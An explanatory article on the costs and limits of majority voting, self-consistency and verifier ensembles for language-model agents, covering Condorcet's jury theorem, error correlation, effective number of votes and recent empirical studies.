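# Voting and verifier ensembles for AI agents: what they cost, how correlated errors limit them, and how to measure diversity

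## Why several attempts or several checkers might beat one

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. One remedy is to run the agent several times and take the most common answer. Another is to have one or more checkers review the work before it is accepted. Both cost money, and how much either one helps depends on whether the attempts, or the checkers, make mistakes on different tasks.

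Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a parcel arrived too late to be useful. The agent opens the order, reads the courier's log, looks up the refund policy, compares the dates and decides whether to pay or refuse. The full record of the run, from the customer's message to the final result, is its trajectory. The shop could start nine runs on the same request, hold back any payment until all nine have finished, and let the results vote. A majority vote needs more than half of the votes. A plurality vote returns the answer with the most votes, even if it has fewer than half. The two rules always agree when the only answers are "pay" and "refuse" and the number of runs is odd. They can differ when a task has many possible answers, because the wrong runs can split among several answers, letting the correct one win a plurality without a majority.

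The shop could also check the agent's results with a verifier, which is anything that scores, accepts or rejects a candidate result. A verifier can be a ten-line program that recomputes whether the parcel missed its delivery date. It can also be a second language model, called a judge, that reads the trajectory and approves or rejects the decision. Several judges can vote, just as several runs can.

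Every extra run or check costs more money. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates the computation for repeated sampling as roughly the number of samples times their length, which for an agent is the length of a whole trajectory. As an invented example, suppose one refund run uses 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and twelve tool calls. Nine runs then use 360,000 tokens and 108 calls. Running them side by side shortens the wait, but the shop still waits for the slowest run and pays for all nine. A judge uses more tokens to read the trajectory, and it can't give a verdict until there is a result.

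### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to an essay on majority decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* lists his strict assumptions. Voters choose between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and p is greater than one half. The voters are independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether the others are. Under these conditions, the accuracy of a majority rises as the (odd) number of voters n grows, approaching 100%.

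To get the accuracy for a given n, add up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the voters are right:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), over all k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 30.9%, exactly four with 36.0% and all five with 16.8%. The vote is therefore right 83.7% of the time. With nine voters the figure is 90.1%.

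It is worth seeing where the gain comes from, because the same algebra explains how voting can do harm. Add two voters to an odd group of n. They can change the result only when the group stands one vote from tipping: either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it was ahead by one and both are wrong. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, uses a formula from Boland (1989) for the net effect. Writing q for 1 − p and m for (n + 1)/2, it comes to

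change in accuracy = C(n, m) × (pq)^m × (p − q).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so adding two voters makes the majority more accurate if each voter is right more often than wrong (p > q), and less accurate if p < q. The gains shrink as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, going from one voter to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds 2.7.

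### The same average, with easy and hard tasks

Now suppose the refund requests differ in difficulty. On half of them the records are clear, and the agent decides correctly 95% of the time. On the other half the courier's log is misleading (for example, it shows a parcel as delivered when the driver left it at a depot), and the agent is right only 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70%. No run has access to another's output, and on any single request the nine runs are independent and have the same chance of being right.

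| Runs | Majority, every task at 70% | Majority, half at 95% and half at 45% | At least one run correct, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.9% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.3% | 97.5% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 69.6% | 99.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 68.9% | 99.8% |

Nine runs cost nine times as much as one and are slightly less accurate overall. On the clear requests, three runs raise accuracy from 95% to 99.3%, so further runs can add less than one point. On the misleading requests p − q is negative, so each added pair of runs lowers accuracy, from 45% with one run to 42.5% with three and 37.9% with nine. Averaged over both halves, accuracy peaks at three runs and then declines. With an unlimited number of runs it would settle at 50%, because the vote would get every clear request right and every misleading one wrong.

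The example does not contradict Condorcet's theorem, because the theorem assumes independence, and the runs are not independent even though they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who do not influence one another can still have correlated votes, because common causes such as shared evidence act on all of them. If a shop learns that one run got a request wrong, it has reason to suspect that the request was misleading, and so to expect that the other runs got it wrong too.

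Applying the theorem to each type of request separately makes the runs independent, but it breaks the assumption of competence, because runs on the misleading type are right less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general tension: the more facts about a case one holds fixed to obtain independence, the more likely it is that voters do worse than a coin flip in some of those cases. The benefit of voting depends heavily on which side of one half their accuracy falls. If accuracy on the misleading requests were 55% instead of 45%, taking nine votes instead of one would raise overall accuracy from 75% to 81.1%.

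The last column of the table shows coverage, also written as pass@k, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Coverage rises to 99.8% while the vote's accuracy falls. The shop would match that coverage if it had a verifier that always recognized the right result, and people usually cite the gap between the two columns to justify spending on verifiers. With only two possible answers, however, coverage overstates the agent's ability, because nine coin tosses would also include the right answer 99.8% of the time. Coverage is more informative on tasks where a lucky guess is unlikely to be right, such as repairing a program.

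The same arithmetic applies to checkers. A judge that approves 95% of correct decisions but catches only 45% of wrong ones is 70% accurate when given equal numbers of both. If nine such judges make independent errors on each decision, a majority vote catches 37.9% of the wrong ones, fewer than a single judge does. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Condorcet implicitly assumed that convicting the innocent and freeing the guilty were equally likely, but a lenient judge is more likely to free the guilty. Requiring all nine judges to approve would stop 99.5% of the wrong decisions, but also 37% of the right ones.

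### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much more often two components (two runs, two models or two verifiers) are wrong on the same task than their separate error rates predict. Measuring it requires an outcome matrix, a table that records whether each component got each task right. In the refund example each run is wrong 30% of the time, so two independent runs would both be wrong on 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of requests. But both are wrong on 0.25% of the clear requests (0.05 squared) and 30.25% of the misleading ones (0.55 squared), or 15.25% overall, which is 6.25 percentage points more than independence predicts. Dividing this excess by 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, the largest excess possible at this error rate, gives ρ = 0.0625/0.21, or about 0.30, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two always fail together.

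From ρ one can work out how many independent votes the nine correlated ones are worth, in a particular sense. Score each run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s be the chance of a 1. Each score has variance s(1 − s), and each pair of scores has covariance ρs(1 − s). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs, of which there are n(n − 1). So

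Var(sum) = n s(1 − s) + n(n − 1) ρ s(1 − s) = n s(1 − s) [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Divide by n² to get the variance of the average score:

Var(average) = s(1 − s) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

An average of independent scores would have variance s(1 − s) divided by their number. Setting the two equal and solving for that number gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For nine refund runs, n_eff is 9/3.38, or about 2.7. As n grows, n_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 3.4 in this example. A hundred runs would give an n_eff of 3.3.

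The formula comes from survey sampling, where Kish (1965) used it to correct for respondents who resemble each other. Bay and Yearick compare repeated attempts at one problem to surveying several people from one household, where asking a fifth family member adds less than asking a stranger. They also show that when ρ varies between pairs, the average correlation over all pairs can replace it, as long as all components are equally accurate.

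A correlation of 0.30 is low compared with those in one recent study. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, sampled 13 open-weight models repeatedly on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. At that mean, an unlimited number of samples is worth only about 1.3 independent ones. The models were small (3 to 20 billion parameters), and the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning. Two models that reasoned first anyway had a lower average correlation, 0.66, so the higher values may not carry over to agents that work through many steps before answering. The preprint's logs are due for release only on publication, so outsiders cannot yet recompute these values.

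The n_eff formula describes the variance of an average, so it is suited to estimating how often an agent succeeds. The accuracy of a vote depends on how errors group together, which pairwise correlation alone does not determine. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote. If n_eff were the size of an equivalent jury, nine votes with an n_eff of 2.7 would score slightly below that, but they reach only 68.9%.

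Kaniovski calculates that a majority vote among three voters, each right 75% of the time and with a correlation ρ of 0.2 between every pair, can be as accurate as 90% or as inaccurate as 70%. Independent voters would reach 84.4%. In the worst case, the three voters are never all wrong together, but exactly two are wrong on 30% of questions, which is enough to lose the vote. In the best case, all three are wrong on 10% of questions, and on the rest at most one is wrong, so the majority is right. Any given pair is wrong together on 10% of questions in both cases, so ρ is the same, and so is the effective number of voters, n_eff, at 2.1. ρ alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a vote is better or worse than a single voter. This is one reason researchers also use other measures, such as the share of tasks on which every component fails.

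### How components come to fail together

The correlation in the refund example comes from shared task difficulty. Statisticians studied correlated voters long before language models. Boland (1989) examined votes that depend on a common external factor, such as the quality of the evidence in court, and Ladha (1992) derived how high the average correlation between jurors can be before Condorcet's conclusions fail, a limit that falls as the jury grows. Fortuna and Bertalanič draw on both for their account of repeated samples from one model. Such samples are independent once the question is fixed, so their ρ equals the variance of the success rate across questions divided by s(1 − s). It reflects how unevenly difficulty is spread across questions, so changing the random seed does not reduce it. In the refund example, success rates of 95% and 45% have a variance of 0.0625, and dividing by s(1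 − s) gives 0.30 again.

Different models can still make the same errors because of shared training or design. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, argue that agents are not independent voters because they often share pretraining data, biases from later training and misleading cues in their prompts. Two models from rival companies may have learned the same wrong reading of a phrase in consumer law, and one ambiguous sentence in the shop's instructions can mislead every model that receives it, including judges. Mixing models does remove some of the correlation. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers, the average error correlation was 0.54, which makes the five worth about 1.6 independent votes. That correlation reflects both common training and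 questions that are hard for any model of this size, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Communication is the remaining way errors become correlated, and the only one in which one component's error causes another's. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) modelled it with an opinion leader whose vote each other voter copies with some probability. The nearest equivalent among language models is a discussion in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 26.5 points with one partner and by 26.6 with 29 partners. Much of that gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, but the study did not test this by having agents revise alone. After revision, teams of 30 were one point less accurate on these problems than teams of five. Fortuna and Bertalanič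 suggest that once several agents hold a wrong intermediate result, the others tend to adopt it. The drop is small and they did not test the explanation directly, but a shop that wants nine separate opinions on a refund has good reason to collect all nine before any agent sees another's.

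## Sampling one model many times and taking the most common answer

The simplest way to collect several votes is to ask one model the same question several times. Self-consistency means doing this and returning the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions with one short correct answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It has four steps:

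1. Write a prompt that leads the model to reason before it answers. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in front of each question.
2. Send the same prompt m times. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable next token, so repeated samples would be nearly identical.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning. For arithmetic, a small program reads the first number after the words "The answer is".
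4. Count identical answers and return the most common one.

The original experiments used 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single answer at temperature zero. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, PaLM 540B (a Google model with 540 billion parameters) rose from 56.5% to 74.4% correct. The other models also improved, though one with 20 billion parameters rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM's gain of 17.9 points required generating roughly 40 times as much text.

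Wang and colleagues expected the method to work because different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that sample. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than the plain count, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its samples. Counting also requires answers that a program can match, since two paragraphs with the same meaning but different wording count as different votes unless something else compares them.

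### The ceiling set by the most common answer

More samples make the vote more stable, but it can still settle on a wrong answer. Bay and Yearick prove this using the law of large numbers. As the number of samples for a question grows, the share that give each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. If one answer is more probable than every other, the vote eventually settles on it. The vote's accuracy on that question therefore approaches 100% if the most probable answer is correct and 0% if it isn't. Average accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

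Coverage is the chance that at least one sample is right. On a single question it equals 1 − (1 − p(correct))^n, where n is the number of samples, so it approaches 100% as n grows if the model has any chance of giving the right answer. When the model's most common answer to such a question is wrong, more samples still raise coverage towards 100%, but they lower the vote's accuracy towards zero.

In an invented example, a model answers two questions. On question A, it is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. On question B, it is right 30% of the time, gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives another 20% of the time. Ties in the vote are broken at random.

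| Samples | Vote correct, A | Vote correct, B | Coverage, A | Coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 27.6% | 78.4% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 25.8% | 92.2% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 73.7% | 21.9% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The model is wrong more often than right on both questions, but voting still produces the right answer to A because that answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

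The number of samples needed to get near the ceiling depends on how the answers are spread. Bay and Yearick summarize the spread by the effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², which is 4.5 for question A and 2.6 for question B. They advise sampling on the order of this number and then stopping. This is a rough guide, because voting can take many more samples when the top two answers are almost equally common. If a model gives one answer 50% of the time and another 48% of the time, the effective number of answers is only about 2.1, but it takes more than 6,000 samples for the vote to return the more common answer 95% of the time.

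### The repeated-sampling logs

The largest public test of repeated sampling is two years old. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama-3 models, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. To estimate coverage for k samples from a log of N samples with c correct ones, they computed the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one correct sample:

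pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

averaged over problems. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This uses all the data, whereas looking only at the first three samples would give a noisier figure.

On MATH, the coverage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When voting or a trained scorer chose the answer, the largest accuracy gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

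Coverage was much more useful when Brown and colleagues could check answers automatically. They ran a DeepSeek model as an agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, and counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the repository's tests. The share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with this model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. But the same tests were used to select successful attempts and to grade them, and a user with a new problem rarely has such a test suite.

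Bay and Yearick reanalysed the mathematics logs and calculated how far correctness is correlated between attempts at the same problem:

| Benchmark and model | One sample correct | Vote correct | Coverage, 10,000 samples | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | not computed | 0.98 | 0.48 |
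| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.48 | not computed | 0.98 | 0.61 |

They left out the vote on MATH because their program could not read that benchmark's answer format. They also studied a Hugging Face log that kept the full text of every answer. The log covers Llama-3.2-1B answering each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, 256 times. Coverage reached 0.88, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 0.45 after about 64 samples. The median effective number of answers per problem was about 13.

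Voting still helped, since a single sample from this model was right only about 27% of the time. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's correct results came from problems like question A, where the model was usually wrong but its errors were scattered across different answers. All these models date from 2024 and most are small. The proof applies to any model, but the ceiling has to be measured separately for each one.

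### Spread of difficulty, dependence between runs, concentration of answers

It is tempting to blame the vote's plateau on correlated errors. Bay and Yearick argue that this mixes up three quantities with different effects.

Differences in difficulty between problems produce the correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 in the table and limit how precisely repeated attempts can estimate a benchmark average. When ρ is 0.47, the formula for the effective number of votes implies that 10,000 attempts at each GSM8K problem give about as much information as two independent attempts. The 1.28 million samples that Llama-3-8B produced on 128 problems therefore estimate its accuracy on problems of this kind about as well as one attempt at each of 270 different problems. This limit applies when generalizing to new problems. Every extra sample still improves the estimate of the model's accuracy on those 128 problems.

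Dependence between runs is what remains once the problem is fixed. Separately drawn samples should have none, and Bay and Yearick checked this on the Hugging Face log, which contains five separate sessions. They compared each problem's success rate across sessions and subtracted the variation expected from chance. The remaining correlation was about 0.0007. Writing ρ_b for the correlation due to difficulty and ρ_w for the dependence within a problem, the total is

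ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) ρ_w.

For this log the formula gives 0.402, and a direct calculation from the pooled attempts gives 0.401. Almost all of the correlation comes from difficulty.

The accuracy of a large vote depends on how concentrated the model's answers are, which ρ does not measure. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on every question in a set. A large vote gets every question right if the model's errors are spread evenly over six answers, but gets every question wrong if they all fall on one answer. The outcome matrix has the same statistics in both cases because it records only right and wrong. Predicting how well a vote will do therefore requires a log of the answers themselves.

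#### Estimating ρ from a sampling log

A log that records how many attempts were correct on each problem is enough to estimate ρ. The standard method compares variation between problems with variation within them. For M problems with n attempts each, let p_i be the share correct on problem i and p̄ the average share. Then

between = n Σ(p_i − p̄)² / (M − 1),

within = n Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / [M(n − 1)],

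ρ = (between − within) / [between + (n − 1) × within].

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of four tasks and succeeds 10, 9, 6 and 3 times. Its average success rate is 70%. The mean square between tasks is 10 × 0.30/3 = 1.0, and the mean square within tasks is 5.4/36 = 0.15. The correlation between attempts at the same task, ρ, is therefore (1.0 − 0.15)/(1.0 + 9 × 0.15) = 0.36, so the ten attempts at each task are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

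Four tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate. Bay and Yearick recommend resampling whole problems, with replacement, to estimate the uncertainty. Even with 128 problems and 10,000 samples each, their 95% interval for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K runs from 0.24 to 0.54. They also warn that the estimate can be negative when a benchmark consists mostly of problems that the model always or never solves, and they set negative estimates to zero.

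The right number of samples depends on the purpose. For estimating a benchmark average at these correlations, about two attempts per problem are enough, and the rest of the budget should go to more problems. For choosing an answer by vote, sampling should stop once the leading answer is stable. If a reliable verifier can recognize a correct result, more samples keep helping, but each one helps less. When difficulty varies widely, the share of unsolved problems tends to fall as n^(−α), where n is the number of samples. With α = 0.5, for example, halving that share takes four times as many samples.

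Bay and Yearick also suggest spreading the answers out by raising the temperature, varying the prompt or mixing models, and predict that this will raise the vote's plateau. They wrote a protocol for testing the prediction but left the experiment to others. The prediction may not hold, because spreading out the wrong answers helps a vote, but the same changes could also spread out the right ones, which hurts it.

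### Small models that lose by voting

Two studies from 2026 measured how often voting replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, 2026; a different group from the earlier study of agents' reasoning trees) tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, two models small enough to run on a phone. The researchers ran each model at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits per parameter, using the first 200 problems of each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. For every problem, they compared one answer at temperature zero with a vote among five samples at temperature 0.7.

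Voting corrected a wrong answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Overall, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark, but fell from 12.5% to 9.5% for compressed Qwen on MATH-500. That drop was measured on 200 problems with a single set of samples, and repeating the measurement with new samples is the first experiment Yang and colleagues would add.

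They then calculated the results of an ideal gate, a rule that votes only on the problems where voting turns a wrong answer into a right one. The gate generates one answer for every problem and four more when it votes, so it averages 1 + 4 × (share of problems helped) answers per problem, compared with 5 for always voting. On compressed Qwen and MATH-500, this is 1.16 answers, or 23% as many as always voting, and accuracy is 16.5% compared with 9.5% for always voting. Across all the comparisons, the ideal gate used 23–30% of the computation of always voting and reached 109–174% of its accuracy.

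Such a gate can't be less accurate than always voting, because it uses the correct answers to decide when to vote. Its lead in accuracy equals the share of problems where voting turns a right answer wrong, so the percentages mainly restate that share relative to a low baseline. A practical gate has to predict from the first answer whether voting will help. Yang and colleagues trained gates on measures of confidence and prompt length, and the best ones skipped 45–99% of the votes and removed 36–79% of the computation. The gate that skipped 99% had in effect switched voting off. These gates kept an estimated 98–99% of the accuracy of always voting, but the confidence intervals reach down to 76–86%, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same problems they used for the evaluation.

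The modal ceiling does not explain all the harm in this study. In 80–90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A lead that thin can arise by chance, and more samples might reverse it, though Yang and colleagues did not test larger votes. The compressed models gave more varied answers than the originals and had thin leads even more often. This is some evidence against making answers more varied indiscriminately, but compression also made the models less accurate overall, so the effects of variety and lower accuracy can't be separated.

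Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, reduced that noise by drawing at least 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna preregistered his hypotheses based on 47 of the questions, and results on the other 151 confirmed them. A workshop accepted the first version of the paper, but reviewers did not see the later additions and corrections.

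Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy fell a little on most questions but rose a lot on a few. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than the accuracy of a single sample, which is below 50% when a wrong answer is the most common. The largest loss was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70. Llama's results are less surprising than Qwen's, because guessing alone would score 25%.

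In Bahuguna's data, the level of agreement among the samples was a poor way to recognize the harmful questions. Where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than where its samples agreed least.

The model's confidence in each answer was no better a guide. In a second run with Qwen, Bahuguna measured how strongly the model preferred its chosen option over the next best when it answered. Even when a sample contradicted the majority, the model typically favoured that sample's answer at odds of hundreds of millions to one. Across the benchmark, the model was somewhat more confident in correct samples than in wrong ones, but he found no detectable difference among samples for the same question. Weighting votes by this confidence would therefore be unlikely to correct the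 majority's wrong answers.

### Stopping before the budget runs out

Taking a fixed number of votes wastes money on questions the first few samples have already settled. Adaptive stopping draws samples one at a time or in small batches and checks after each batch whether to continue. The safest rule stops when the leading answer can no longer lose. In a vote of nine with two options, sampling stops as soon as one option has five votes.

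This rule returns the same result as the full vote. On the invented refund requests from the previous section, it needs an average of 5.3 runs for the clear requests and 7.5 for the misleading ones. The overall average is 6.4, which is 29% fewer than the full nine. The rule is slower, though, because the shop can't start all nine runs at once. It also uses the most runs on the misleading requests, where voting does harm, because those votes are the most evenly split.

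Looser rules stop when the leader only looks secure, which saves more samples but can change the result. Yang and colleagues describe several, including Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal, Madaan and others, 2023), which stops when the running count appears to have settled, and later rules that also use the model's confidence or the quality of each sample's reasoning. Other methods predict how many samples will be needed before drawing any, or divide one sample budget among many questions. The possible saving depends on the starting point. Cutting a vote from five samples to two reduces sampling by a factor of 2.5, whereas taking one sample instead of voting reduces it by a factor of five. Yang and colleagues did not compare their own gate with any of these methods.

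Bahuguna tested a simple rule of this type. It draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise takes a vote of 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each within 0.2 points of the accuracy from always using 64 votes. The rule used an average of 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama, or 63% and 71% of the full 64.

Adaptive stopping saved samples partly because 64 votes were more than the task needed. A fixed vote of 32 scored 36.2% for Qwen and 30.3% for Llama with half the samples. The stopping rule scored less than one point higher for each model, while using 26% more samples for Qwen and 43% more for Llama. Bahuguna did not compare it with a fixed vote that used the same number of samples. Adaptive stopping is designed to reproduce the full vote's result, so it reduces the number of samples without raising the modal ceiling.

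### Results on reasoning models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that reason only when prompted to. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are now the usual choice for hard tasks. Bahuguna tried to repeat his experiment on three of them through paid online services but could not. One was unavailable, and the other two often reached their token limit before answering. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, gave no answer within 4,096 tokens.

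*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares single answers with five-sample votes for somewhat older frontier models and for small models, using 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of the questions, and when they were wrong they usually repeated the same wrong answer five times. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 wrong answers and changed no correct answers to wrong ones, a gain of 1.7 percentage points for five times the samples. The small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of the questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For one of them, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 58 correct answers to wrong ones.

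*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a preprint with a broader comparison, provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help non-reasoning models three times as much as reasoning models. With reasoning, the remaining errors fall on fewer distinct answers, which makes them harder to outvote, but the number of problems where this matters is also smaller by a factor of 2.7. The evidence that concentrated errors reduce the benefit of voting is weak (p = 0.10), and reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training data. The preprint also covers seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain count after correction for multiple tests.

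Another option is to keep the vote as a default and overrule it when a further check disagrees. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines this on competition mathematics with three open reasoning models, using additional reasoning and executed programs as checks. With the programs, different agreement thresholds produced similar gains in accuracy but turned different numbers of right answers wrong. A team that considers breaking a correct decision worse than missing a faulty one would need to see both how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were made wrong.

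No measurements of self-consistency appear to exist yet for the leading models of autumn 2026. If these models resemble GPT-5 on the law school questions, most of their errors will be cases where every sample gives the same wrong answer. An adaptive stopping rule would then accept those answers after the minimum number of samples, because it can't distinguish them from correct answers to the easiest questions.

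## Running a whole agent several times

Self-consistency works well when an attempt uses little compute, ends in a short answer and has no side effects. An agent's run may meet none of these conditions. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug returns a patch, a set of edits to one or more files. Two correct patches can differ in every line, so counting identical patches may give ten candidates one vote each. Designers can instead have the runs vote on something smaller, such as whether to pay a refund, or use best-of-N, in which a verifier scores N finished candidates and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

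Runs are also expensive, because the model re-reads the trajectory so far before each new step. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the text it reads, although providers discount repeated text. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) measured the cost on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues that people have checked for clarity. On average, ten runs of Gemini 3 Pro on one issue read 6.8 million tokens, wrote 106,000 and cost $2.88.

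Running an agent several times can also repeat actions that can't be undone. Nine refund agents free to act would pay the same customer nine times. Each run therefore needs its own copy of the environment (a sandbox), and only the winner's changes should reach the real one. For software, the sandbox is usually a container that holds the repository and everything it needs to run. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-World* that such containers take a lot of resources to build and maintain, because every repository has its own installation procedure. A payment can't be copied, so each refund run has to end in a proposal, and the shop carries out the winning proposal once, after the vote. Sandboxes also keep the runs independent. Without them, one run could edit a database that the next run reads and pass on an error.

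### Agreement works better as a filter than as a vote

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested how much voting helps a simple research agent. The agent answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. It could search for documents, open them and give an answer, and a run took about five steps. Mehta ran it ten times per question with each of four models, 8,000 runs in total, then drew groups of three runs from the logs to compare a majority vote with a stricter rule under which the agent answers only when all three runs agree.

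| Model | One run | Vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Answering only when all runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered tasks by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only 1.2 for Gemini. With Claude, this filter gives a correct answer on 54% of all tasks, compared with 81.5% for a single run, and someone still has to handle the 38% of tasks on which the runs disagree. (Mehta calls the share of tasks answered "coverage", which is different from pass@k.)

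Voting and filtering give different results because they treat split tasks differently. When three runs agree, a vote returns the same answer as any single run, so voting can only change the result when they disagree. Mehta's figures imply that, compared with a single run, voting raised accuracy on split tasks from 71% to 73% for Claude and from 58% to 62% for Llama. Filtering sets split tasks aside instead of answering them, which raises average accuracy because the remaining tasks are easier for the model. Gemini gained little from filtering because it was right on about 70% of its split tasks, almost as often as on its unanimous ones.

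Neither method corrects an error that the agent repeats in every run. Mehta called a task consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of tasks were consistent but had a wrong most common answer. Such tasks made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, which fits with Llama gaining the most from voting. With ten votes instead of three, Llama's gain rose to 4.4 points, while Gemini's accuracy fell to 0.4 points below that of a single run.

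Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong action commits the agent to a bad path, but the evidence is mixed. Llama was less accurate on tasks where its runs had diverged by the second step (71.7%) than where they diverged later (85.8%). But for all four models, agreement at the second step predicted whether the final answer was correct only slightly better than chance, or no better. Difficult questions also cause both disagreement and errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistent behaviour and correctness remained for three models but disappeared for Claude. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistently "wrong" answers were right but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

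In Bahuguna's results on graduate-level science questions, however, agreement was a poor guide to correctness. His models were right on only about a third of the questions, while Mehta's were right on 72–82%. When a model is usually right, most of its unanimous answers will be right too. Even then the filter can fail, as it did with Gemini, so anyone who plans to rely on it should first test it on tasks with known answers.

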